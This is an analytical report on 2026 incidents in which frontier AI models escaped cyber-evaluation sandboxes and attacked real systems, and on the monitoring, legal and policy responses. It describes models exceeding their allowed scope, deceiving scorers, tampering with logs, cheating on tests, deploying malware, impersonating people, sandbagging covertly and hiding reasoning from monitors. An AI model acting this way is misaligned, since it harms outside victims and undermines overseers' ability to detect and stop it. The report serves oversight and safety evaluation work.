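OpenAI then took more than a week to learn that its models had attacked another company. On 17 July, as a worried customer, it asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. KQED reports that Hugging Face had already detected the attack and shut it down on its own. In its first disclosure, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true only in a limited sense, because the 19 July alert concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems.

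### Would the production guardrails have caught it?

OpenAI claims in its technical report that the guardrails it uses for customers "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". It tested this afterwards, using a different method for each safeguard.

The part about classifiers is almost certainly true, but it proves very little. Every ExploitGym task asks for an exploit, so a classifier that detects exploits will flag honest and dishonest attempts alike. Wang and colleagues had already shown that OpenAI's filters stopped GPT-5.5 on the whole benchmark. If the classifiers had been blocking requests in July, they would have prevented the test as well as the intrusion. If they had only raised alarms, they would have flagged nearly every run, and staff could not have told which runs had left the sandbox.

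To assess the system prompt, OpenAI created a test that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. With the production harness and system prompt, the rate "can drop" to less than 1% of its level under the generic prompts. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and does not publish the original rate or the number of runs. It attributes the result to the Codex set-up in one passage and to the ChatGPT set-up in another.

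A hundredfold reduction would be valuable, but it might not have prevented the attack. Forlini reports that the outside investigators identified about 1,200 agents that had been in contact with one another, about 700 of which joined the attack. If the production prompt had cut the number of attackers by a factor of 100, about seven would still have joined. They would have had much less to build on than 700 did, but it did not take hundreds of agents to start the attack.

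OpenAI also does not say whether the models solved as many ExploitGym tasks with the production prompt as without it. If they did, OpenAI could have used the prompt in July without affecting the measurement. If the score fell, evaluators would at least know how much the extra protection lowers it.

OpenAI ran auto-review on records of the intrusion and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested. That is good evidence that auto-review could have detected the attack. Even with only a 60% chance of flagging each dangerous action, independently of the others, it would have flagged at least one in 99% of runs that contained five. But a replay cannot show what a model would have done after being blocked, and models this persistent might have learned which actions auto-review misses. OpenAI also does not report how many harmless actions auto-review would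 have flagged.

OpenAI's most specific claim is that the chain-of-thought monitor it was using by late August would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods by studying this incident, an advantage no monitor could have had in July, and the next incident may look different.

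Two other findings make the claim more believable. The models wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer, so even a mediocre monitor would have had plenty of evidence to find. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions, but OpenAI found that none of these attempts affected the logs its monitors used.

These results are about detection, and OpenAI had already detected something on 27 June. An alert on 9 or 10 July would have prevented the intrusion only if the staff who received it had stopped the tests. The results support the narrower conclusion that customers' versions of these models are much less likely to behave this way unnoticed. They also weaken any claim that OpenAI could not have prevented the intrusion, because it already had the right kind of tools and had left them switched off.

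### What a capability test needs to switch off

The test's purpose justified removing the blocking classifiers and some of the refusals, but not leaving off the chain-of-thought monitor, which only reads logs. OpenAI has since required this monitoring when its strongest models use tools in tests.

An alarm in a hacking test could go off when the model contacts the wrong target. An alarm for hacking in general would be useless because every run contains an attack. Each ExploitGym run has an assigned target, and contact with another company's production servers is outside the task whatever the model's reasons, so staff could stop the run without first judging the model's intentions.

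The same distinction would allow some blocking. No ExploitGym task requires a model to break into Hugging Face, so a safeguard that stopped only such actions would not lower an honest score. Blocking actions inside the target would need some care. GPT-5.5 retrieved 90 flags without using the assigned flaw, often because it had found a better one nearby. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign of skill, and a safeguard that enforced the expected solution too strictly would hide that skill.

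Monitoring would also have improved the measurement, because when a model can cheat, the evaluator has to examine how it got the answer, and the monitor reads that same evidence.

Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they classified a flaw as impossible to exploit, which may have lowered their scores. OpenAI's models rarely stopped early, and they were more likely to leave their assigned task the longer they reasoned. Cutting the budget would reduce this risk, but it would also hide the ability to carry out long attacks, which developers most need to measure. Evaluators could keep long runs and watch them more closely than short ones, especially on tasks that no model has solved.

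A monitor also has to be inaccessible to the model. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the models read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A stronger sandbox would help, but *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) cites researchers who said that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

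### Criticism from outside

Some critics objected to OpenAI's account of the incident as well as to the test. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that the first disclosure was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Three days after that disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating.

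Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

OpenAI's August report met part of this demand. In it, OpenAI gives a detailed chronology and admits that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But Forlini points out that the report omits the prompt OpenAI gave the models. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI told the models to stay within their targets, or what it told them to do if a task seemed impossible. If the models ignored a clear instruction, that would suggest a different problem than if OpenAI never gave one.

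OpenAI also allowed an outside investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days working at OpenAI's premises. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. They stated that, apart from exceptions noted in their report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

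This gives their account of the models' behaviour some independence. But OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, so the decision of 27 June fell outside their review. The guardrail test results also still depend on OpenAI's own work. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators could then search a model's training data for similar behaviour. Such access would matter here because OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

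California's SB 53 did not cover the incident. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this duty begins when a model goes on the market. OpenAI never marketed the research model that did most of the damage. Rules that apply only after a product launch will often miss internal tests, when a model is likely to have the fewest safeguards.

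American states used their general powers instead. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) that 15 states were demanding an explanation. They also wanted OpenAI to suspend the testing that had led to the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A short suspension was reasonable while OpenAI repaired its systems, but a long one would have left OpenAI, and anyone relying on its risk assessments, knowing less about what the next model could do.

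### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, two months after his office announced an investigation. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

The suit claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers the public. It also claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its models were escaping, despite assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

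Bonta also describes the intrusion as one of many incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. These cases were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after strengthening its security, OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had left its sandbox, but nobody intervened for another two hours. If this is accurate, OpenAI still had trouble acting quickly on an alert.

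OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that California seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major AI developers had found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He cited the detailed reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misbehaving agents. He said the company would keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards.

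Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached real systems during tests, so OpenAI is right that it is not the only developer with this problem. But this doesn't settle whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate, because a problem that every major developer had identified would be easier to foresee.

OpenAI's published findings help Bonta on foreseeability. The company had two warnings by the end of June and a confirmed compromise by 5 July, and it says monitoring could have caught the activity. In OpenAI's favour, it had tested the sandbox, and the models got out through flaws nobody had known about. A court may have to decide whether OpenAI needed to foresee these particular flaws or only that a capable hacking model might find some. After 5 July, it would be hard for OpenAI to deny that it could foresee a model finding some flaw. The claim that OpenAI misled the public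 depends more on what it had promised and whether those promises covered internal tests.

The penalty could be small. California wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, though it might count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it considers illegal, which could cost far more.

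A court order might change OpenAI's conduct more than a fine would. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments. Such an order would let OpenAI keep testing models with reduced refusals and no blocking classifiers, as long as someone monitored the run and could stop it.

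## Outside evaluators who test models without safeguards

OpenAI ran its July test itself, but developers also give less restricted models to contractors and governments. One organisation then controls the model while another builds the network it attacks, and each may assume the other has blocked access to the internet.

### Why outsiders receive these models

Outside evaluators, like OpenAI's own testers, need reduced safeguards because a refusal or a block would hide what the model can do. Anthropic adds in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that partners offer an independent assessment and more varied test environments than it could build alone. In 2024, AISI argued that governments have a further reason to do their own testing, because state evaluators have national security expertise that helps them judge the risks.

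Outside evaluators reach Anthropic's models through an API, so Anthropic can monitor what the models write, while the evaluators can see what leaves the test network. No common standard assigns responsibility for this monitoring. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, found that access to frontier models varied enormously between countries, companies and individual agreements, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

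### The 2026 incidents compared

Anthropic disclosed three breaches on 30 July and a fourth in September. All four happened in test environments that Irregular built. AISI disclosed its own incident on 4 August in its *Incident Report* (2026).

| Model | Safeguards off | Internet access | Who noticed | Time until noticed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Cyber safeguards | On by mistake | Anthropic | About seven months | Break-ins at outside organisations |
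| Claude Opus 4.7 | Cyber classifiers and misuse monitoring | On by mistake | Anthropic | Up to three months | Bulk copying of one company's user data, and some deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Cyber classifiers and misuse monitoring | On by mistake | Anthropic | Up to three months | Malicious code on 15 systems, and a break-in at a security company |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Cyber classifiers and misuse monitoring | On by mistake | Anthropic | Several weeks | A break-in at one company |
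| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in AISI's tests | Cyber classifiers | On deliberately | AISI's security team | Up to three days | None found, though the models targeted real people |

Meta has also disclosed that its models reached real systems during tests. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* describes another disclosure from early August involving OpenAI models and a private security tester.

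AISI noticed its incident much sooner than Anthropic noticed its own. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic was initially able to reach two victims, and neither had detected anything.

### Four breaches in Irregular's test environments

Each test was a capture-the-flag task. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not limit where it could look for the flag. The machines were actually online, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

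During an evaluator's test, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching a simulated target company, found a real company with the same name and attacked it in four separate runs. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on.

Mythos 5 published malware in a public registry, where it was available for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. One of the 15 systems that ran it belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

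The classifiers were off and the network was open, but Anthropic had left the models' safety training in place. The breaches therefore show how these models behaved when that training was almost the only barrier.

Anthropic initially called the breaches closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, arguing that the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September, it withdrew much of this defence and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

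Anthropic tested the explanation by restarting Mythos 5 partway through the recorded run with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. When Anthropic showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the attack. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in a way that justified continuing, and had been reckless about possible harm.

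The same method made the internal model's decision to stop look less reassuring, because the model continued the attack on most of the reruns. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clear statement of which systems were in scope might have prevented that breach.

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs but missed the oldest case, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these tests in August while preparing material for METR.

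Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It provides better evidence than the first review did, although it still relies on one Claude model to detect another's misconduct.

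### Prohibited shortcuts in cyber tests

AISI found that models commonly broke a test's rules without harming anyone outside it. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July, defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking an explicit rule in order to reach the goal. Examples include searching the internet for the answer and attacking the machine that runs the test instead of the assigned target.

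All five models in the analysis tried to cheat. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI found these cases with an automated monitor that may have missed others, so it treats the rates as minimums. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks training methods matter more than capability alone.

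Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is. If a model honestly solves 40% of the tasks and gets through another 12.6% by cheating unnoticed, its score will be 52.6%. The actual effect should be much smaller, because many attempts to cheat fail and AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing results. AISI knows of no successful cheating in its published scores, but it can't guarantee that it found every case.

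Checking also takes time, which evaluators may not have when a developer wants to release a model quickly. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Asking models whether they cheated is a poor substitute for checking what they did. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss cases visible in a record of the model's actions.

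In one example from AISI, a configuration error had made a task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and failed, but AISI thought it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

### AISI's tests on the live internet

Four days after AISI published that example, models it was testing began taking unauthorised action against people outside the test. AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using 122 runs across seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had also left internet access on, partly so that the models could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it.

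In ten of the runs, models took 19 actions beyond what the test allowed. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 used fake identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. The model also sent real people messages and files meant to get them or their AI tools to run harmful code.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Mythos 5's total may overstate how often it would start such an attack on its own, because its runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

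AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had nothing designed to monitor the tests as they ran, and its general security system caught the problem only after it had happened.

Some prompts contained an error that made the task seem impossible to solve without going beyond its scope. This explains part of the behaviour, but in other runs the model did the same thing despite having what it needed for the intended solution. AISI had not specifically told the models to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed such instructions.

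AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, states that it remains uncertain how far Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. This matters for judging the model's alignment, but the maintainer needed protection whether or not the model understood. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

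AISI used what it had learned from these incidents to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. This time it simulated the internet as well as the target, so no attack could reach a real system. It again switched off the cyber classifiers.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed such an attack.

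Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The 29.2% therefore partly reflects the automated reply, and a person who replied "no" might have prevented some of the attacks.

AISI's 29.2% figure is the rate at which Astra attacked in the test. The chance that a customer's copy will attack someone also depends on how often customers put the model in a similar situation and how often the safeguards fail to stop it, neither of which AISI measured. Suppose one session in 10,000 resembles the test, the model attacks in 29.2% of those, and the safeguards miss a tenth of the attacks. About three sessions in every million would then end in a completed attack. If only one session in a million resembled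 the test, the rate would be about one in 34 million.

The result is more useful for comparing models, because Astra and its predecessors faced the same scenario. It also gives a reason not to rely on Astra's training alone when someone switches the classifiers off. But Astra may have noticed that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result, which AISI considers the main limitation. This could bias the result in either direction, because a model might attack more freely if it thinks no real people are involved, or less freely if it suspects a test.

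OpenAI reached a different conclusion after running its own tests. It reported in its safety overview that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, since a model can improve on average and still get worse in one kind of situation. In September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

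In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 breach, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave on the real internet. Their 30% rate can't be compared with Astra's 29.2% because the scenarios were different.

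### Who answers for containment?

Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is reasonable for a company that supplied the model and the prompt, but it doesn't establish who should have noticed the open network. In September, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unusual traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. In August he had asked about earlier signs, and he wrote that Anthropic had not answered.

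Anthropic has acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Irregular could have prevented the breaches by checking the network, and Anthropic could have done so by reading what its models wrote. Making each company fully responsible for checking would be safer than dividing the responsibility, because one company's mistake could not then cause a breach alone.

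AISI bears more responsibility for its own incident because it chose to leave internet access on. It had accepted that risk with earlier, less capable models and admits it did not reconsider quickly enough. OpenAI's 21 July disclosure also gave it a reason to check before starting.

If Anthropic had promptly warned everyone who held a less restricted version of Mythos 5, AISI might have turned off internet access. Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests on 23 July and knew by the next day that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. AISI began its runs with the same model on 25 July. Anthropic's published chronology includes warnings to Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but none to other evaluators.

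Casar also objected to Anthropic's claim that its production safeguards would have prevented the breaches, because no outsider could check it without the logs. Anthropic later released the Mythos 5 transcript and gave more detail. It found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three breaches it disclosed in July, which is unsurprising because the tests asked the models to attack something. Claude Code's safeguard against dangerous actions would have stopped two of the three.

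A newer monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, including the model's reasoning, caught the other breaches but missed the one by Mythos 5. The model had concluded that it was in a simulation, and its argument led the monitor to the same conclusion. An evaluator relying on such a monitor could miss the most serious case, so evaluators have good reason to watch network traffic as well.

METR is investigating all four breaches under an initial eight-week agreement with Anthropic. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. This should let METR check Anthropic's account of its own role, though Irregular is not a party to the agreement.

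### New rules for evaluators

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, as Reuters reported, and had resumed them by 31 August. It asked every organisation that tests those models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it describes in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

- Tests run in a sandbox without internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before each evaluation.
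- The evaluator first has the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close human supervision, and confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes out of scope.

Anthropic also wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which remains valid even if someone has left the network open. If the prompt instead says "You do not have internet access," an open network makes that statement false and could lead the model to treat any website it reaches as part of the simulation.

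Most of these rules should not lower an honest score, but removing internet access might, because a real attacker can look things up and download tools. When a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

AISI adopted similar changes. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is introducing real-time monitoring and extra checks that tasks are solvable. Mathur reports that both Astra models solved Zero Energy with the internet off, so the misconfigured router in that range put nobody outside AISI at risk.

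The new practices are voluntary commitments to Anthropic and cover its unreleased models, so an evaluator could follow them for Claude and use a weaker set-up for another company's model. In August, Anthropic was still developing similar guidance for customers with access to Mythos 5, who also use it without cyber safeguards.

Evaluators are moving to more realistic tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tasks that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. A model that succeeds has found a weakness that may also exist on other people's machines, so a mistake in the sandbox could do more damage than in a test with planted flaws.

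## GPT-6 Astra: safeguards that apply during development

A model can cause harm before its developer releases it, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its higher threshold, Critical, even if no customer will ever use the model. OpenAI first applied this rule to GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

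### What makes a model Critical

A model with suitable tools can meet OpenAI's Critical cyber criterion in two ways. The first is to find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

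A thief would not need a Critical model to rob Marlow Freight, because the company has only ordinary defences. A Critical model could carry out a similar attack on a bank or an electricity network, using flaws that the defenders had never had a chance to fix.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of risk | Many more attacks of existing kinds | Attacks with no ready precedent |
| When safeguards against severe harm must be in place | Before release | During development, whatever the release plans |
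| If they are inadequate | OpenAI does not release the model | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate ones |

A High classification also has some effect before release on security and, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed, on large-scale internal use, but only a Critical classification can stop training.

When OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025, it had not yet specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. It had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

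### Testing a Critical model with its refusals removed

OpenAI's framework also requires capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. For a High model, OpenAI can test that version in the laboratory and protect only the version it sells, but for a Critical model it also needs to protect the laboratory version, which is more dangerous than the one it sells.

With refusals and blocking classifiers off, OpenAI has to rely on isolation, monitoring, access controls, and the model's tendency to stay within its task. Removing refusals doesn't necessarily remove that tendency, since a model can be willing to attack its assigned target and still leave other machines alone.

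Theft is another danger. Someone who stole a version of Astra that rarely refuses requests would not need a jailbreak, and OpenAI could not cut off their access by closing an account. OpenAI therefore encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI made its main decisions about Astra in less than a month.

| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
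| 7 August | Announces that it "cannot rule out" Critical, and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Sets out new rules for training and testing, and discloses a two-week pause in some training |
| 28 August | Restarts its largest reinforcement learning run, which it had held back for longer |
| 1 September | Designates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Begins the release |

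Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt tasks and rewards it for good results. The model often has tools and may run for a long time, so training itself can lead to an intrusion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the Hugging Face intrusion, in which Astra played no part, and early evidence about Astra.

*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company paused work on Astra that fell short of the new controls and continued some training and evaluations that met them. A strict reader of the framework could object that OpenAI should have halted development until it had published a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that the halt applies only to models that have reached Critical, and that it did not conclude Astra had done so until 1 September. For models that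 OpenAI only expects to reach Critical, the framework requires additional safeguards, and OpenAI added some.

I find OpenAI's reading defensible, but it depends on what counts as a standard. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra's most dangerous skills, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The requirement set no maximum failure rate or response time, so an outsider could not use it to tell whether a safeguard passes.

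A complete halt would also have held up safety research, which was part of the paused work. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects to the more secure systems.

### The evidence for the designation

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorized some of the flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

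The most direct evidence came from long laboratory attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised it for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer its research.

Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser's protections and run commands on the computer. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

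Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra also completed nine of the ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench at least once; seven months earlier, GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so the designation required some judgement. Caution makes sense here because both targets were hard to break into and the experts had given Astra no technical help. Waiting until Astra had broken into many more systems would have meant running further dangerous tests before applying the safeguards meant for them.

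### The terms of release

Most customers received a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would initially have Astra's most advanced cyber features. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue. In November, it gave selected Red customers the less restricted GPT-6 Cyber.

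OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests when an account appears risky. This could make a stolen or suspicious account less useful without restricting other users, though a hired security tester's account may also look suspicious.

Customers' copies of Astra run under a monitor similar to the one OpenAI uses internally. It checks the model's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and can stop an action that appears unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task ends. OpenAI warned that the monitor might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks not obviously related to security.

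OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model despite these difficulties. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

### Whether Astra stays within its limits

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents Astra as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. The evidence for better alignment comes partly from tests in which the model could try to get around an obstacle.

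| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a decision by auto-review | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another way after a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour in simulated programming work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI built the test containing the planted target from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, the kind that had led to the Hugging Face intrusion. It ran the test in a simulated environment, with safeguards that monitored the models but did not intervene, so it could see what the models would do without putting anyone else at risk.

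Astra could still attack in some runs even if its measured rate is zero. If a model behaved well in 500 independent runs, its true rate of attack could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence, which would mean about 60 attacks in 10,000 similar tasks. Results can also change with the scenario, as in AISI's simulation, where Astra did attack targets outside its task.

The programming test covered 54,218 real tasks from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI kept each earlier conversation fixed and had the models produce only the final turn, so the test is weaker evidence about misbehaviour that develops over a long session. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. In one flagged case, Astra found a service's secret credential and used it to read messages without asking. In another, it changed a safeguard that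 prevented staff from deploying unreviewed code.

Astra also showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI still found a similar improvement after excluding those cases. Apollo Research saw such signs in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one of the higher reasoning settings. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence either way.

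### Why Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought as well as its actions, but Astra can do more than Sol without writing its reasoning down. AISI estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra had a 50% chance of solving mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes. The figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes.

Astra also has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model with this ability might be able to leave incriminating plans out of its reasoning.

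The loss matters less when a monitor can also see actions. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the planted target and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. A monitor that saw only the reasoning missed some of the successful attacks, while one that saw everything caught them all. In a different test, Astra was asked to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's own systems, and it sometimes avoided triggering the highest-priority alert, which pages the security team.

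Sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, is harder to detect from a model's actions. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the affected answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

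Astra's ability to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, casts little doubt on the Critical designation, because a model can't fake a working exploit. It is more worrying where OpenAI found that Astra had *not* reached a threshold, such as the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had to tell Astra to underperform in the sandbagging tests, so they show its ability to sandbag rather than its tendency to do so.

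Forkast reports that two researchers, Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, have said publicly that they are deeply concerned about the decline. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it has not said what the limit is.

### The new rules for training and testing

OpenAI's August rules cover the model's environment, its behaviour and the people watching it. Work that runs model-written code now needs stronger isolation. OpenAI designed its network controls so that one compromised service should not be enough to give a model access to the internet or other internal networks. The strictest controls apply to Astra, cyber models and all other cyber work.

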